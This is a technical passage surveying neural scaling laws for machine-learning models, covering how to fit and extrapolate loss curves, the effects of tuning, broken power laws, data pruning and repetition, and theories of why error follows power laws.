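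Learning-rate decay was the most valuable refinement after tuning. The team kept the learning rate constant during each main run and saved eight evenly spaced checkpoints. They then continued training from each checkpoint for another 25% of the steps taken so far, lowering the learning rate almost to zero. This gave eight finished runs of different lengths for about 2.1 times the compute of the main run, instead of the 5.6 times that eight separate runs would have needed.

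Decay cut the squared error by 98%, which makes the typical error about a seventh as large. Choosing the best settings separately for each training length cut the squared error by half. Forcing b_N and b_D to be equal slightly improved the forecasts for the test size but worsened those for the validation sizes.

These results qualify the advice to use every checkpoint. A checkpoint taken at a high learning rate has some extra loss that decaying the rate would remove. This probably matters little when the forecast is 4% off anyway, but a developer who needs a forecast accurate to within 1% should consider adding branches in which the learning rate is decayed.

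### Why small models are harder to tune

Close to the best settings, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from them, but not in every direction. For example, a higher learning rate might be harmless if the batch size rises with it. Lourie and colleagues call the number of directions that matter the effective number of hyperparameters, written here as k.

A combination of settings has a loss within e of the best if its distance from the bottom of the valley is at most proportional to √e. The share of combinations that qualify is therefore proportional to e^(k/2). It follows that, after M random tries, the gap between the best loss found and the best possible one shrinks on average as

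M^(-2/k).

This ignores the noise from random seeds and applies only to settings already in the valley.

Lourie and colleagues estimated that k falls to about 1 as models grow, and a smaller k greatly reduces the number of tries needed. If the valleys are otherwise alike, 14 tries with k = 1 get as close to the best loss as 100 with k = 2 or about 860 with k = 3.

Good settings are also rarer for small models. Of the random combinations tried, 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, and 28.1% did at 134 million. At these rates, four random tries would all miss that range 72% of the time for the smaller model and 27% of the time for the larger one. For the smaller model, 16 tries would still all miss it 27% of the time, but 64 tries would do so only 0.5% of the time. This is consistent with the number of tries at which the scaling law became visible.

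Poor tuning thus raises the losses of the smallest models most, which distorts the fitted exponent and floor. The models that need the most tuning also take the least compute to train. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million. Lourie and colleagues do not know whether sensitivity to tuning would fall with size in the same way under newer schemes for setting up networks, some of which aim to keep the best learning rate constant as models grow.

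### A more pessimistic survey

Lourie and colleagues cite *(Mis)Fitting*, a 2025 survey by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, as evidence that scaling laws fitted to models with 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable. One of the survey's two kinds of evidence is a count of what 51 papers reported. Of these, 28 described how they fitted their curves, 19 shared their analysis code, and 17 released the losses or the trained models. These gaps make many laws hard to reproduce, but they don't show that the laws are wrong.

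The survey team also fitted the Chinchilla formula to the recovered DeepMind runs, to Porian and colleagues' runs and to their own models, which had 12 million to 1 billion parameters. When they left out their models above about 100 million parameters, the predicted best ratio of tokens to parameters changed greatly. The result also depended on the range of ratios in the fit. They got a best ratio below 18 for budgets above 10^22 operations when they used only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and one above 22 when they used only runs with at least 22.

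Much of the disagreement with Lourie and colleagues concerns how far a law must extrapolate. The survey team compared predictions above 10^22 operations, while the largest run in the 2026 study used less than 2 × 10^19. When extrapolating that far, small errors in the two exponents can greatly change the best ratio. Lourie and colleagues report a similar problem with the separate laws they fitted to independent samples of 128 runs per size. These laws agreed well near the measurements but had very different floors.

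Tuning explains another part. The survey team found that the best learning rate for their smallest models was four times that for their largest. Using a single learning rate for all sizes greatly changed the fitted law, as Lourie and colleagues' account would suggest. The survey team's main fits did use the best learning rate for each size and amount of data, but tuning only the learning rate can still leave small models poorly tuned.

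The two positions are therefore compatible. Well-tuned models with a few million parameters follow a scaling law that can predict the loss of models several times larger, but tuning cannot make that law precise at hundreds of times the compute. The survey's results are also weaker evidence of error than they may seem, because the team often judged a fit by how closely it matched DeepMind's published law, which came from a faulty fit.

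### Making the fit

The test runs should cover a wide range of sizes, with ratios of tokens to parameters both above and below the expected optimum, or the fit may return a ratio near the edge of the tested range. Most of the surveyed papers that gave a number used fewer than 50 data points per law, and some used only four. The experimenter should decide which early checkpoints and failed runs to exclude before seeing how the exclusions affect the forecast.

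Fitting also requires an objective, the measure of misfit that the constants are chosen to minimize. Choshen and colleagues used the squared difference between predicted and measured loss. DeepMind used the Huber penalty on the difference between the logarithms of the two losses. When Choshen and colleagues repeated their analysis with a Huber penalty, they saw the same trends. In the survey, changing the objective altered the law less than many other choices did, but the recommended model sizes still varied widely. Mlodozeniec and Frei mention, without giving figures, that comparing logarithms improved extrapolation.

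A search program then adjusts the constants. It can get stuck in a poor solution, so researchers, including those at DeepMind, usually start it from many combinations of starting values and keep the best result. When the survey team fitted the recovered DeepMind runs starting from DeepMind's published constants, they got nearly the same constants back, although a grid of 4,500 starting points led to a better fit. More starting points usually help, but on the Llama 3 runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei got a better fit from 32 than from 3,125.

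Their alternative is a search that gives a guaranteed limit on how far its result is from the best fit. It divides the possible values of the constants into boxes and calculates a lower bound on the misfit within each box. The bound is easy to calculate because they rewrite the formula so that raising any constant raises the predicted loss of every run. The lowest and highest corners of a box therefore give the lowest and highest predictions within it. The program discards any box that cannot contain a better fit than the best one found so far, splits the others and repeats. Finding a nearly optimal fit this way is practical for the five constants of the Chinchilla formula, but calculating the full range of forecasts from all the fits that are almost as good still required too much computation.

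To estimate the uncertainty, the experimenter can resample the runs by drawing from the original set at random, allowing repeats, until the new set is the same size, and then fitting the law again. After several hundred repetitions, the spread of the forecasts shows how much they depend on the particular runs. Each repetition needs a full search for the best fit. DeepMind's searches stopped early, which made its intervals far too narrow. If the fit includes several checkpoints from each run, it is safer to draw whole runs, because chance differences between runs affect all of a run's checkpoints together. Resampling can't reveal an error that affects the whole set, such as poor tuning of all the small models or a formula of the wrong shape.

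The usual safeguard is to leave the largest run out of the fit and then predict it, which can reveal such errors. If the prediction is good, the experimenter fits the law again with every run included. Most of the surveyed papers reported no meaningful check of their law. The held-out run provides a fair test only once, because someone who tries ten methods and keeps the one that best predicts it has in effect used it in the fit. Lourie and colleagues avoided this by choosing their methods on two sizes and testing them on a third. Even a fair test has limited reach, since correctly predicting a run ten times larger is weak support for a forecast a thousand times beyond the fit.

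### How a small error spreads

The three-run example from the start shows why distance matters so much. The true curve has b = 0.3 and a floor of 1.5, and the three losses had no noise. If the third loss came out at 1.826 instead of 1.816, the error would be about half a percent, well within the variation between random seeds.

The drops between runs are now 0.628 and 0.305. Their ratio, computed before rounding, is 2.061 instead of 1.995, so b rises from 0.300 to 0.314. The third run's excess is 0.305 / 1.061 = 0.287, which puts the floor at 1.826 − 0.287 = 1.539. At X = 10^7, the excess is 0.287 / 2.061² = 0.068, and the forecast is 1.607 instead of 1.579.

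The error in the forecast is almost three times the error in the measurement, and it continues to grow with distance:

| X | True loss | Forecast | Forecast error as a share of the true excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 1.816 | 1.826 | 3% |
| 10^6 | 1.658 | 1.678 | 13% |
| 10^7 | 1.579 | 1.607 | 34% |
| 10^8 | 1.540 | 1.572 | 80% |
| 10^9 | 1.520 | 1.555 | 175% |
| Unlimited | 1.500 | 1.539 | |

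As scale grows, the forecast error levels off at 0.039 nats, which is the error in the estimated floor. But it grows without limit as a share of the excess loss, the only part that scaling can reduce. The true curve reaches the loss forecast for X = 10^8 at only X = 1.4 × 10^7, so the forecaster would overestimate the scale needed for that loss by a factor of 7. The forecaster would also conclude that a loss of 1.53 is impossible at any scale, although these models reach it at about X = 2.6 × 10^8.

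Most of this damage comes from not knowing the floor. If the experimenter knew the floor was 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the excess, the same mistake would raise the forecast at 10^7 by only 0.005. Lourie and colleagues worked out that a run's influence in such a fit grows with the distance to the target and with the run's own distance from the middle of the fitted range, measured on a log scale, so an error in a middle run hardly matters.

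When the floor is unknown, the forecast is sensitive to the middle run, because the estimated floor depends on how sharply the curve bends. In the example, an error of 0.01 in the second loss lowers the forecast at 10^7 to 1.556, almost as large a change as the one from the third loss. The same error in the first loss raises it only to 1.584. If all three losses have independent errors of about 0.01, the typical error is about 0.04 in the forecast and 0.06 in the floor.

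A change in one constant can also offset a change in another. Across families, Choshen and colleagues found that a larger exponent usually came with a larger coefficient, and that three combinations of the five constants accounted for over 99% of their variation. They suggest that the formula may need fewer constants. Part of the pattern may be geometric, though, because a is the excess at X = 1, far below any real run, and a steeper line through the same measurements has to be higher at that point.

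### Choosing a design when the floor is uncertain

Lourie and colleagues tried their method on the question of where to put the normalisation layers in a transformer, a question the field had taken about three years to settle. These layers rescale the numbers passing through the network to keep them in a steady range. The original 2017 design placed them after each block's output was added to its input (post-norm). Later designs moved them to the start of each block (pre-norm), and by 2020 most researchers preferred this arrangement.

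The team trained pre-norm and post-norm versions with 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters. For pre-norm, they tried 128 combinations of settings at each size. Post-norm was harder to tune, so they tried about 510 at each of the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. The runs together took about as much compute as five runs with a billion parameters. The team fitted the laws to the two smaller sizes and checked them on the largest. The pre-norm law predicted the held-out losses very well, and the post-norm law predicted them reasonably well.

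Pre-norm scaled better over the range of sizes the team tested. Beyond that range, the fitted curves crossed and post-norm eventually did better if each design had its own floor, but if both shared a floor, pre-norm stayed ahead and its predicted advantage grew with compute. The two fits predicted the held-out size about equally well, so that check did not show which was better.

The researchers recommended pre-norm because it did better near the measurements and was easier to tune. This is a sensible way to use small runs, but they already knew which design the field had chosen. Someone without that knowledge who trusted the curves with separate floors would have chosen post-norm.

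## Error curves that depart from a single power law

Two curves can fit the same small runs about equally well and still give opposite forecasts, as the two fits for pre-norm and post-norm transformers did. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) therefore argue that researchers should judge a formula by its error on larger runs that were not used to fit it. They also propose a more flexible formula, and later researchers have proposed curves that bend several times.

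### Judging a formula by its forecasts

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed why the fit alone can mislead. They trained a vision transformer on a collection of 300 million images and measured its error on ImageNet after it had seen ten labelled examples per class. They fitted the usual law with a floor to results from up to 500 million training examples (counting repeats), then compared its forecasts with results from one to two billion. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 were hard to tell apart over the fitted range, because changes in the floor and the coefficient a could offset the change in exponent. An exponent of 0.24 fitted best, but 0.40 gave the best forecast. With ten times the data, the excess error shrinks by a factor of 1.7 if the exponent is 0.24 and 2.5 if it is 0.40.

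Their new formula allows for small runs that do little better than guessing:

(error − floor) / (g − error)^k = a X^(-b),

where g is the error from guessing. With k = 0, this is the usual law. With k above 0, the left side grows without limit as the error approaches g, so the curve flattens at the guessing level, much as Rosenfeld and colleagues' envelope does. Near the floor, the denominator hardly changes and the power law returns.

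The team tested this on an artificial problem with 20% of the labels flipped, so that the lowest possible error was known. The usual law was accurate only when the fit excluded the small datasets, while the new formula worked with or without them.

The team compared four formulas on 92 learning curves from real data, fitting each formula to the lower half of the range and forecasting the upper half. The new formula was the most accurate on more than 70% of the 72 image curves. For language-model loss it was only slightly better than the usual law, probably because those curves were already in the power-law region. On ten curves for language tasks, it tied with the formula that Bansal and colleagues had used for translation. All these forecasts reached at most twice the largest scale in the fit, so they provide little evidence about extrapolations like GPT-4's.

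### Several power laws joined together

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a curve made of several power-law segments with smooth transitions, or breaks, between them. With one break, the formula is

error = floor + a X^(-b) × [1 + (X/X₁)^(1/f)]^(-cf).

The floor and a have their usual roles, b is the exponent before the break, and X₁ is the scale at which the curve breaks. Far below X₁, the bracket is close to 1, which leaves the usual law. Far above X₁, the bracket is close to (X/X₁)^(1/f), and raising that to the power −cf gives (X/X₁)^(-c). The exponent after the break is therefore b + c. A positive c makes the curve steeper after the break, and a c below −b makes the error rise.

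The last constant, f, sets how gradual the break is. If c = 0.5 and f = 1, the excess error at X₁ is 29% below the value where the two straight segments would meet on log-log axes. With f = 0.1 it is only 3% below, so the curve has a sharp corner.

Each additional break multiplies the excess by another bracketed factor and adds three constants to the formula. With two breaks, the formula can follow double descent, in which error falls, rises and then falls again as scale grows. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) also gives double descent as an example of a curve that simpler formulas cannot follow.

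The broken law gave the best forecast for 50 of 72 image tasks and 15 of 20 language tasks on Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' benchmark. The table lists typical forecast errors for a few of these tasks.

| Task | Power law with floor | Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' formula | Broken law |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, large ResNet | 12.7% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 4.6% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
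| Caltech101 (photographs of objects), MLP mixer | 8.3% | 16.5% | 19.3% |
| Unit conversion, language model | 0.8% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Language-model loss (rescaled), 1.07 billion parameters | 0.17% | 0.13% | 0.10% |

Adding constants to the power law improves predictions greatly for ImageNet and negligibly for language-model loss. Extra constants can also make predictions worse, as on Caltech101, where the most flexible formula missed by more than twice as much as the plain power law.

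Caballero and colleagues also forecast some of GPT-3's benchmark scores from the seven smaller models in its series, extrapolating more than tenfold in N. A one-break curve has six constants, so fitting it to seven points leaves almost no data to check the fit. For many other tasks, they found that seven points were too few because results varied too much between random seeds.

### Breaks beyond the largest run

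With enough segments, a broken power law can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit is weak evidence for it. A forecaster also needs to know whether the curve breaks again at larger scales, and small runs may show no sign of this.

How clearly the runs before the break show a sign of it depends on f. In the example with c = 0.5, a run at a tenth of X₁ has an excess error 4.7% below the first power law if f = 1, which careful measurements could detect. If f = 0.1, the difference is about five parts in a trillion at a tenth of X₁ and 0.005% at half of X₁, both far smaller than the variation between random seeds.

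Caballero and colleagues tested this limit on a small transformer that learned to add four-digit numbers. They trained it on 144 to 1,008 examples and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size. The error began to fall much more steeply at about 415 examples, but they could forecast the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. They then generated noise-free points from the fitted formula, to imitate an unlimited number of runs, and the forecast still required points up to about 415 examples.

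They therefore accept the objection for sharp breaks, writing that there is currently no way to extrapolate past one that lies far enough beyond the largest run. A gradual break is easier to anticipate, but only with precise measurements. The broken law is thus most useful for predicting error past a break that the runs have already reached.

### Several inputs at once

In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Caballero and colleagues extended the broken law to several inputs that change together, such as N, D, the number of training steps and the learning rate. The position of a break in one input can depend on the others. The formula also includes terms that push the error up, because a learning rate can be too high and a model can overfit. The simplest pattern of this kind is

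error = a X^(-b) + c X^h,

in which the first term falls with X and the second rises, so the error is lowest somewhere in between.

The unified law gave the best forecasts on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. The laws it was compared with included three reduced versions of itself that could approximate the same curves with enough breaks. Its advantage over these versions therefore came from its built-in structure, not from greater flexibility.

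The law is still limited in forecasting past a break. One test used a puzzle in which a network must discover which 4 of 40 binary digits determine the answer. The network shows no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps. Even when the points had no noise, fitting the law required some close to each break.

### Removing uninformative examples

The usual data law assumes that a larger dataset is a larger random sample from the same source. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of selecting the examples instead.

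The analysis starts with a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. With random examples, its error falls as 1/D, because each new example gives less information about the boundary than the last. Examples close to the boundary are harder to classify and more informative. Keeping only a fixed share of the data, say the hardest 20%, makes the error fall exponentially at first with the number of examples kept, but it then falls as 1/D again. The exponential decline lasts only if the share kept shrinks as the original dataset grows. When the original dataset is small, keeping the easiest examples works better.

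This result concerns the number of examples used for training, but someone must still collect the much larger set they are chosen from. It also requires an accurate ranking. If the model that ranks the examples has a boundary tilted 10 degrees from the true one, keeping less than 24% of a large dataset brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. Below these limits, the error follows a power law again.

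Sorscher and colleagues found declines faster than a power law for ResNets on three image collections, including ImageNet. On ImageNet, the best of the ten ranking methods they compared could discard only about 20% of the images with almost no loss of accuracy. Baidu's exponent of 0.488 for top-5 error implies that discarding a random 20% would raise the error by about 11%. The best existing methods needed a great deal of compute. Their own method needed less, and it grouped similar images without using labels and treated the least typical ones as hard.

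*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score individual examples generally fail once 30% or less of the data remains, and so cannot beat the power law there. The objection is serious because the theory depends on increasingly severe pruning. Sorscher and colleagues matched full-dataset accuracy on CIFAR-10 with only 10% of its images, but their model had already been trained on a much larger collection. Their experiments show that selecting data can make error fall faster than a power law over a limited range, but not whether this continues at larger scales.

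### Repeating the same text

A developer who runs out of new text can train on the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, to measure what the extra passes are worth. They kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced D with a smaller, effective amount of data:

effective D = U + 15U × (1 − e^(-(R − 1)/15)),

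where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes, and 15 is a fitted constant. (They adjusted N in a similar way for models too large for their data.) By this formula, four passes are worth 3.7 passes' worth of fresh text, 16 are worth 10.5, and no number is worth more than 16.

Their largest model's loss was only 0.5% higher after four passes through 44 billion tokens than after one pass through 178 billion. But in some runs with many passes, such as one with 44, the loss rose partway through training, and the formula greatly underestimated the final loss. The team left such rises out of the formula because they expected suitable regularisation to prevent them.

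Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, included them. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes, and compared each repeated run with one pass over the same text and with an equal number of fresh tokens. The extra loss relative to fresh tokens followed a power law that rises:

extra loss = 0.0203 z^1.07 bits per byte, with z = (R − 1) N / U.

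N here includes the embeddings. Doubling the model's size without adding text therefore roughly doubles the penalty.

About a quarter of the repeated runs that had a comparable single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss than that pass. An effective-data formula cannot represent this, because the effective amount of data never falls below U, the number of unique tokens. Adding a penalty in z to the Chinchilla formula reduced the typical misfit from 13% to 3%. With 500 million unique tokens, the lowest predicted loss came from a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes. Using more compute for either parameters or passes raised the predicted loss, at least within the tested range.

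The second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh text. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D counts all training tokens, including repeats. That is 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula does not reach the same point until about 25 passes. Part of this gap may come from inferring the value of repeated text from a fitted law. Chai and Xiong point out that where the loss curve is flat, a tiny error in the loss becomes a large error in the effective amount of data. They read the values from measured curves instead, but their models were much smaller and they used a single training recipe, so better regularisation might allow more passes.

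The loss depends on when the repeats occur as well as on the number of passes. Training repeatedly on one part of the text before moving to the next gave a loss up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than spreading the same repeats across the run. On the data that Muennighoff and colleagues released, the unified law's typical forecast error was 0.8%, compared with 6.2% for their own formula.

### A strict test on child-scale text

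Most of the evidence for scaling laws in language comes from models trained on far more text than a child hears. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained models with 14 million and 92 million parameters on transcripts of recordings from children's homes, and on artificial dialogues written for a two-year-old. They used eight dataset sizes from 25,000 to 3.2 million words, with three random samples at each size, and fitted the losses with the usual power law plus a constant floor.

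Before looking at the results, they set five requirements for an adequate fit:

- **Stable constants.** The exponent had to lie between 0.05 and 1.5, with a margin of error no larger than half its value. Searches from different starting points had to agree.
- **Better than simple alternatives.** The power law had to beat a straight line in the logarithm of D by at least 2 points on the corrected Akaike criterion, a score that penalises both misfit and extra constants. It could be at most 2 points worse than a parabola.
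- **No pattern in the misses.** The curve had to explain at least 98% of the weighted variation, with no very large miss and no more than four misses in a row on the same side.
- **Accurate predictions.** When the researchers left out each size in turn, the curve had to predict at least seven of the eight to within two standard deviations, with an average error at most 10% above the parabola's.
- **Agreement between samples.** Each of the three samples had to give a usable exponent consistent with the overall estimate.

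None of the four combinations of model size and text source met all five conditions. For the smaller model on the home recordings, the power law explained 96.5% of the variation, but the straight line did better on the Akaike criterion, scoring 58.5 against the power law's 71.9 (lower is better). In the leave-one-out tests that Feng and Frank describe as representative, the power law predicted at most two of the eight sizes to within two standard deviations.

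A straight line fitted the results better over this range, but it cannot be the true law because it would eventually predict a negative loss. The training recipe may partly explain the better fit. Every model made 20 passes through its text, and even the largest dataset had less than one word for every four parameters of the smaller model. Feng and Frank tried seven other recipes, and the original was never the best. In 14 of 20 cases, the best recipe used stronger regularisation and 40 passes. Uneven tuning may therefore have distorted the curve, as it did for Lourie and colleagues' smallest models.

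Feng and Frank do not conclude that power laws fail for small datasets in general. Few earlier laws have been tested this strictly, so it is unclear how many would pass.

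## Why error falls as a power law

A strict test like Feng and Frank's can show whether a power law describes a set of runs, but not why. A theory would have to explain the shape of the curve and predict the exponent. A forecaster also needs a reason to expect the same exponent in runs larger than those used to fit it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, lists at least three distinct explanations and describes the causes of scaling laws as poorly understood.

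### The exponent from ordinary statistics

For a model with a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data, the error in each estimated parameter shrinks as 1/√D. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of that error, so the excess loss shrinks as 1/D. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) points out that such arguments give exponents of 0.5 or 1, depending on the error measure, and not the much smaller ones found for language. He conjectures that smaller exponents require data of unlimited complexity, so that a model always has more to learn.

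Real networks show an exponent of 1 under some conditions. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* reports that when networks with about 1,000 parameters were trained on far more examples than parameters, the gap between their loss and its lowest value shrank in proportion to 1/D. For very wide networks trained on about 100 examples, the gap shrank in proportion to 1/width. The result held for several architectures and datasets. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same 1/D argument in choosing their formula for N and D.

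*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) analyses linear models. The resource that limits performance in these models has an exponent that depends on the data and the model, while the other resource has an exponent of 1, which the paper calls trivial. The useful theories are therefore about the limiting resource.

### Dividing a smooth surface into pieces

Suppose a network has to learn a smooth function of d variables, each between 0 and 1. One crude method is to cut the space into cubes with sides of length s and store one value for each cube. This takes N = s^(-d) values. Within a cube, the function differs from the stored value by an amount proportional to s, so the squared error is proportional to s², or N^(-2/d). If each cube gets a sloping plane instead of a constant, the differences shrink to s² and the squared error to s⁴. In terms of N,

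excess error ∝ N^(-4/d).

In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) argue that neural networks do something similar. Many networks compute functions made of flat pieces, and extra parameters allow smaller pieces. The exponent is the same for cross-entropy as for squared error, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence also grows with the square of small errors.

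Here d is the number of independent ways the data vary that matter for the task. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, but d can be much smaller because neighbouring pixels are usually alike. A similar argument applies to the dataset size D. The distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(-1/d), so the exponent for D should also be of order 1/d.

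To test the theory, Sharma and Kaplan needed to measure d separately from the exponent. They used the activations in a trained network's last hidden layer to compare each example's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. The higher the dimension, the closer these two distances are.

They generated data with random "teacher" networks that had 2 to 19 inputs, then trained networks of many sizes to imitate them. The measured dimension was very close to 4/b, as predicted. When they added the outputs of two separate three-input teachers, the measured dimension roughly doubled, but the exponent stayed near its value for one teacher. The theory predicts this, because a network can learn the two parts separately. Small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 also fitted the prediction, but *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* found a less clear relation on standard image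 datasets.

For language, the theory is much less successful. OpenAI's exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small version of GPT-2. They consider this compatible with the theory because special structure in the data can raise the exponent above 4/d, which makes 4/d a lower limit. With d = 90 that limit is 0.044, which is too loose to be of much help in a forecast. Halving the excess would take about 6 million times as many parameters with an exponent of 0.044, but only 9,100 times as many with 0.076.

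The mismatch is probably worse than it looks, because the theory describes the excess loss, whereas 0.076 is the exponent for the whole loss. Epoch AI's re-fit of the Chinchilla formula includes a floor and has a model-size exponent of 0.35, which would imply a dimension of about 11.

### Learning skills in order of frequency

Tokens are separate symbols, so it is unclear what smooth surface a language model would be dividing up. Hutter's own model has no such surface. His learner memorises labelled items and makes a mistake only on items it has never seen. If item k makes up a share p_k of the data, the expected error after D examples is

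error = sum over k of p_k (1 − p_k)^D,

the chance that item k comes up multiplied by the chance that it was absent from the training data.

If a finite number of items are all equally common, this error falls exponentially. If the frequencies fall exponentially from one item to the next, the error falls as 1/D. To get an exponent below 1, Hutter used frequencies that follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do (Zipf's law). When p_k is proportional to k^(-(1+q)), the error falls as D^(-q/(1+q)).

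*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended this idea from memorised items to skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. In this model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first.

A short sum shows how this produces a power law. Suppose a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of all tokens requires skill k: half of them require the first skill, a sixth the second, a twelfth the third, and so on. Each token that requires a missing skill adds 1 nat to the loss. Because 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), almost everything cancels when we add up the skills after the nth:

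(1/(n+1) − 1/(n+2)) + (1/(n+2) − 1/(n+3)) + … = 1/(n+1).

This is the excess loss of a network that has learned the first n skills. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, and the network needs to see 100 examples of a skill to learn it, the costs are:

| Skills learned | Excess loss (nats) | Frequency of the last skill | Training tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 1 in 90 | 9,000 |
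| 99 | 0.01 | 1 in 9,900 | 990,000 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 1 in 999,000 | 99.9 million |

Reducing the excess error by a factor of 10 requires about 10 times as many parameters but about 100 times as much data, because the next skills to be learned also appear less often in the data. The exponent is therefore about 1 for N and 0.5 for D. By the same reasoning, if skill frequencies are proportional to k^(-(1+q)), the exponents are b_N = q and b_D = q/(1 + q).

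*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* uses much the same sum in a version of the dimension theory for linear models. There the items are independent patterns of variation in the data, ranked by strength, and D examples are enough to learn roughly the first D. The two accounts are therefore mathematically closer than they seem, though N and D have the same exponent in the linear models.

Michaud and colleagues tested their model on an artificial problem of 500 tasks. In each task, the network had to work out whether a particular set of three binary digits, hidden among 100, had an odd or even sum. They set q to 0.4, for which the model predicts exponents of 0.4 for N and 0.29 for D, and the measured losses roughly matched both predictions. Networks learned each task abruptly, at a different scale, but the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly.

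The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia models. On some tokens the loss dropped at a single model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on several skills at once, which is plausible but conflicts with the simple sum's assumption of one skill per token. They also grouped tokens into apparent skills automatically and found that the frequencies roughly followed the expected power law, a result they call tentative.

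The predicted relation between the two exponents, b_D = b_N/(1 + b_N), also fails for the main language results. It predicts that the data exponent is always smaller than the model-size exponent, but in both cases it was larger. OpenAI measured 0.076 for model size, which implies 0.071 for data, but the measured value was 0.095. The Chinchilla re-fit gave 0.35 for model size, which implies 0.26 for data, but the fitted value was 0.37. Different assumptions about how many parameters or examples a skill requires might fix this, but they would need support from evidence other than the exponents they are meant to explain.

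### An exponent from the statistics of text

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* bases its explanation on two measurable properties of text rather than on skills, which cannot be observed. Its central idea is that a model trained on more data can use words further back in the text.

The first property is how quickly extra context reduces uncertainty about the next token. In the theory, the uncertainty after n tokens of context falls towards its final value as n^(-γ). The second is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. The theory assumes that the strength of this link falls as n^(-β) for tokens n positions apart.

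A link between tokens n places apart can help a model only if the training data reveal it. Chance variation in the counts of token pairs shrinks as D^(-1/2), so the link stands out from the noise when n^(-β) is larger than about D^(-1/2). The greatest usable distance is therefore

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β)).

If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its excess loss is the uncertainty that remains after n* tokens of context, which is proportional to (n*)^(-γ). Substituting for n* gives

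excess loss ∝ D^(-γ/(2β)).

The team measured both properties in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText-103. To find β, they counted how often each pair of tokens occurred n places apart and subtracted the frequency expected if the tokens were unrelated. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, this gives a table of 8,192 rows and columns for each distance. They took the largest singular value of each table, which measures its strongest pattern, and fitted a power law to these values across distances.

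The team could not estimate γ by counting, because almost every long sequence of tokens is unique, so they trained language models and recorded the loss after one token of context, after two, and so on. These losses can only overestimate the true uncertainty, but for short contexts they stopped changing as the training set grew. Several kinds of transformer and a Mamba model gave consistent curves, which suggests that γ depends on the text rather than the architecture.

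For TinyStories, these values imply that doubling the usable distance takes 3.4 times as much data and removes 20% of the excess loss, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.185. To test this, the team trained new models on datasets of many sizes, tuning the training settings for each and confirming that a larger model would not do better. The table gives the predictions plus or minus one standard error, and 95% intervals for the fitted exponents.

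| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
| Fitted to the five smallest datasets | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Fitted to all the reported datasets | 0.149–0.175 (12 sizes) | 0.147–0.161 (8 sizes) |

The agreement is impressive because no constant in the prediction was adjusted to match the learning curves. The team also checked the separate learning curves for each context length. When they divided D by n^(2β) and multiplied the loss by n^γ, curves that had been far apart nearly coincided. For a Llama-style model trained on TinyStories, however, the curves lined up best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, below the measured value.

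The match has weaknesses. For TinyStories, the fitted exponent falls as larger datasets are included, until its interval barely overlaps the prediction. The models' limited context may be responsible, since the theory stops applying once n* approaches the maximum context length. Leaving the loss floor out of the fit would have the same effect. The derivation concerns the excess loss above that floor, but the team fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the total loss, both for γ and for the learning curves. This lowers both slopes, so they could agree without either being the exponent of the excess loss.

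The WikiText-103 prediction also uses few measurements. The central value of γ comes from the first three context lengths, and β comes from six distances of up to 32 tokens, because the decay changes slope at longer distances. Even if the theory is right, uncertainty in the exponent makes a long forecast imprecise. With 10,000 times as much data, the predicted excess shrinks by a factor of 2.9 to 4.6 for WikiText-103 and 4.9 to 6.2 for TinyStories.

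### Power laws without power laws in the data

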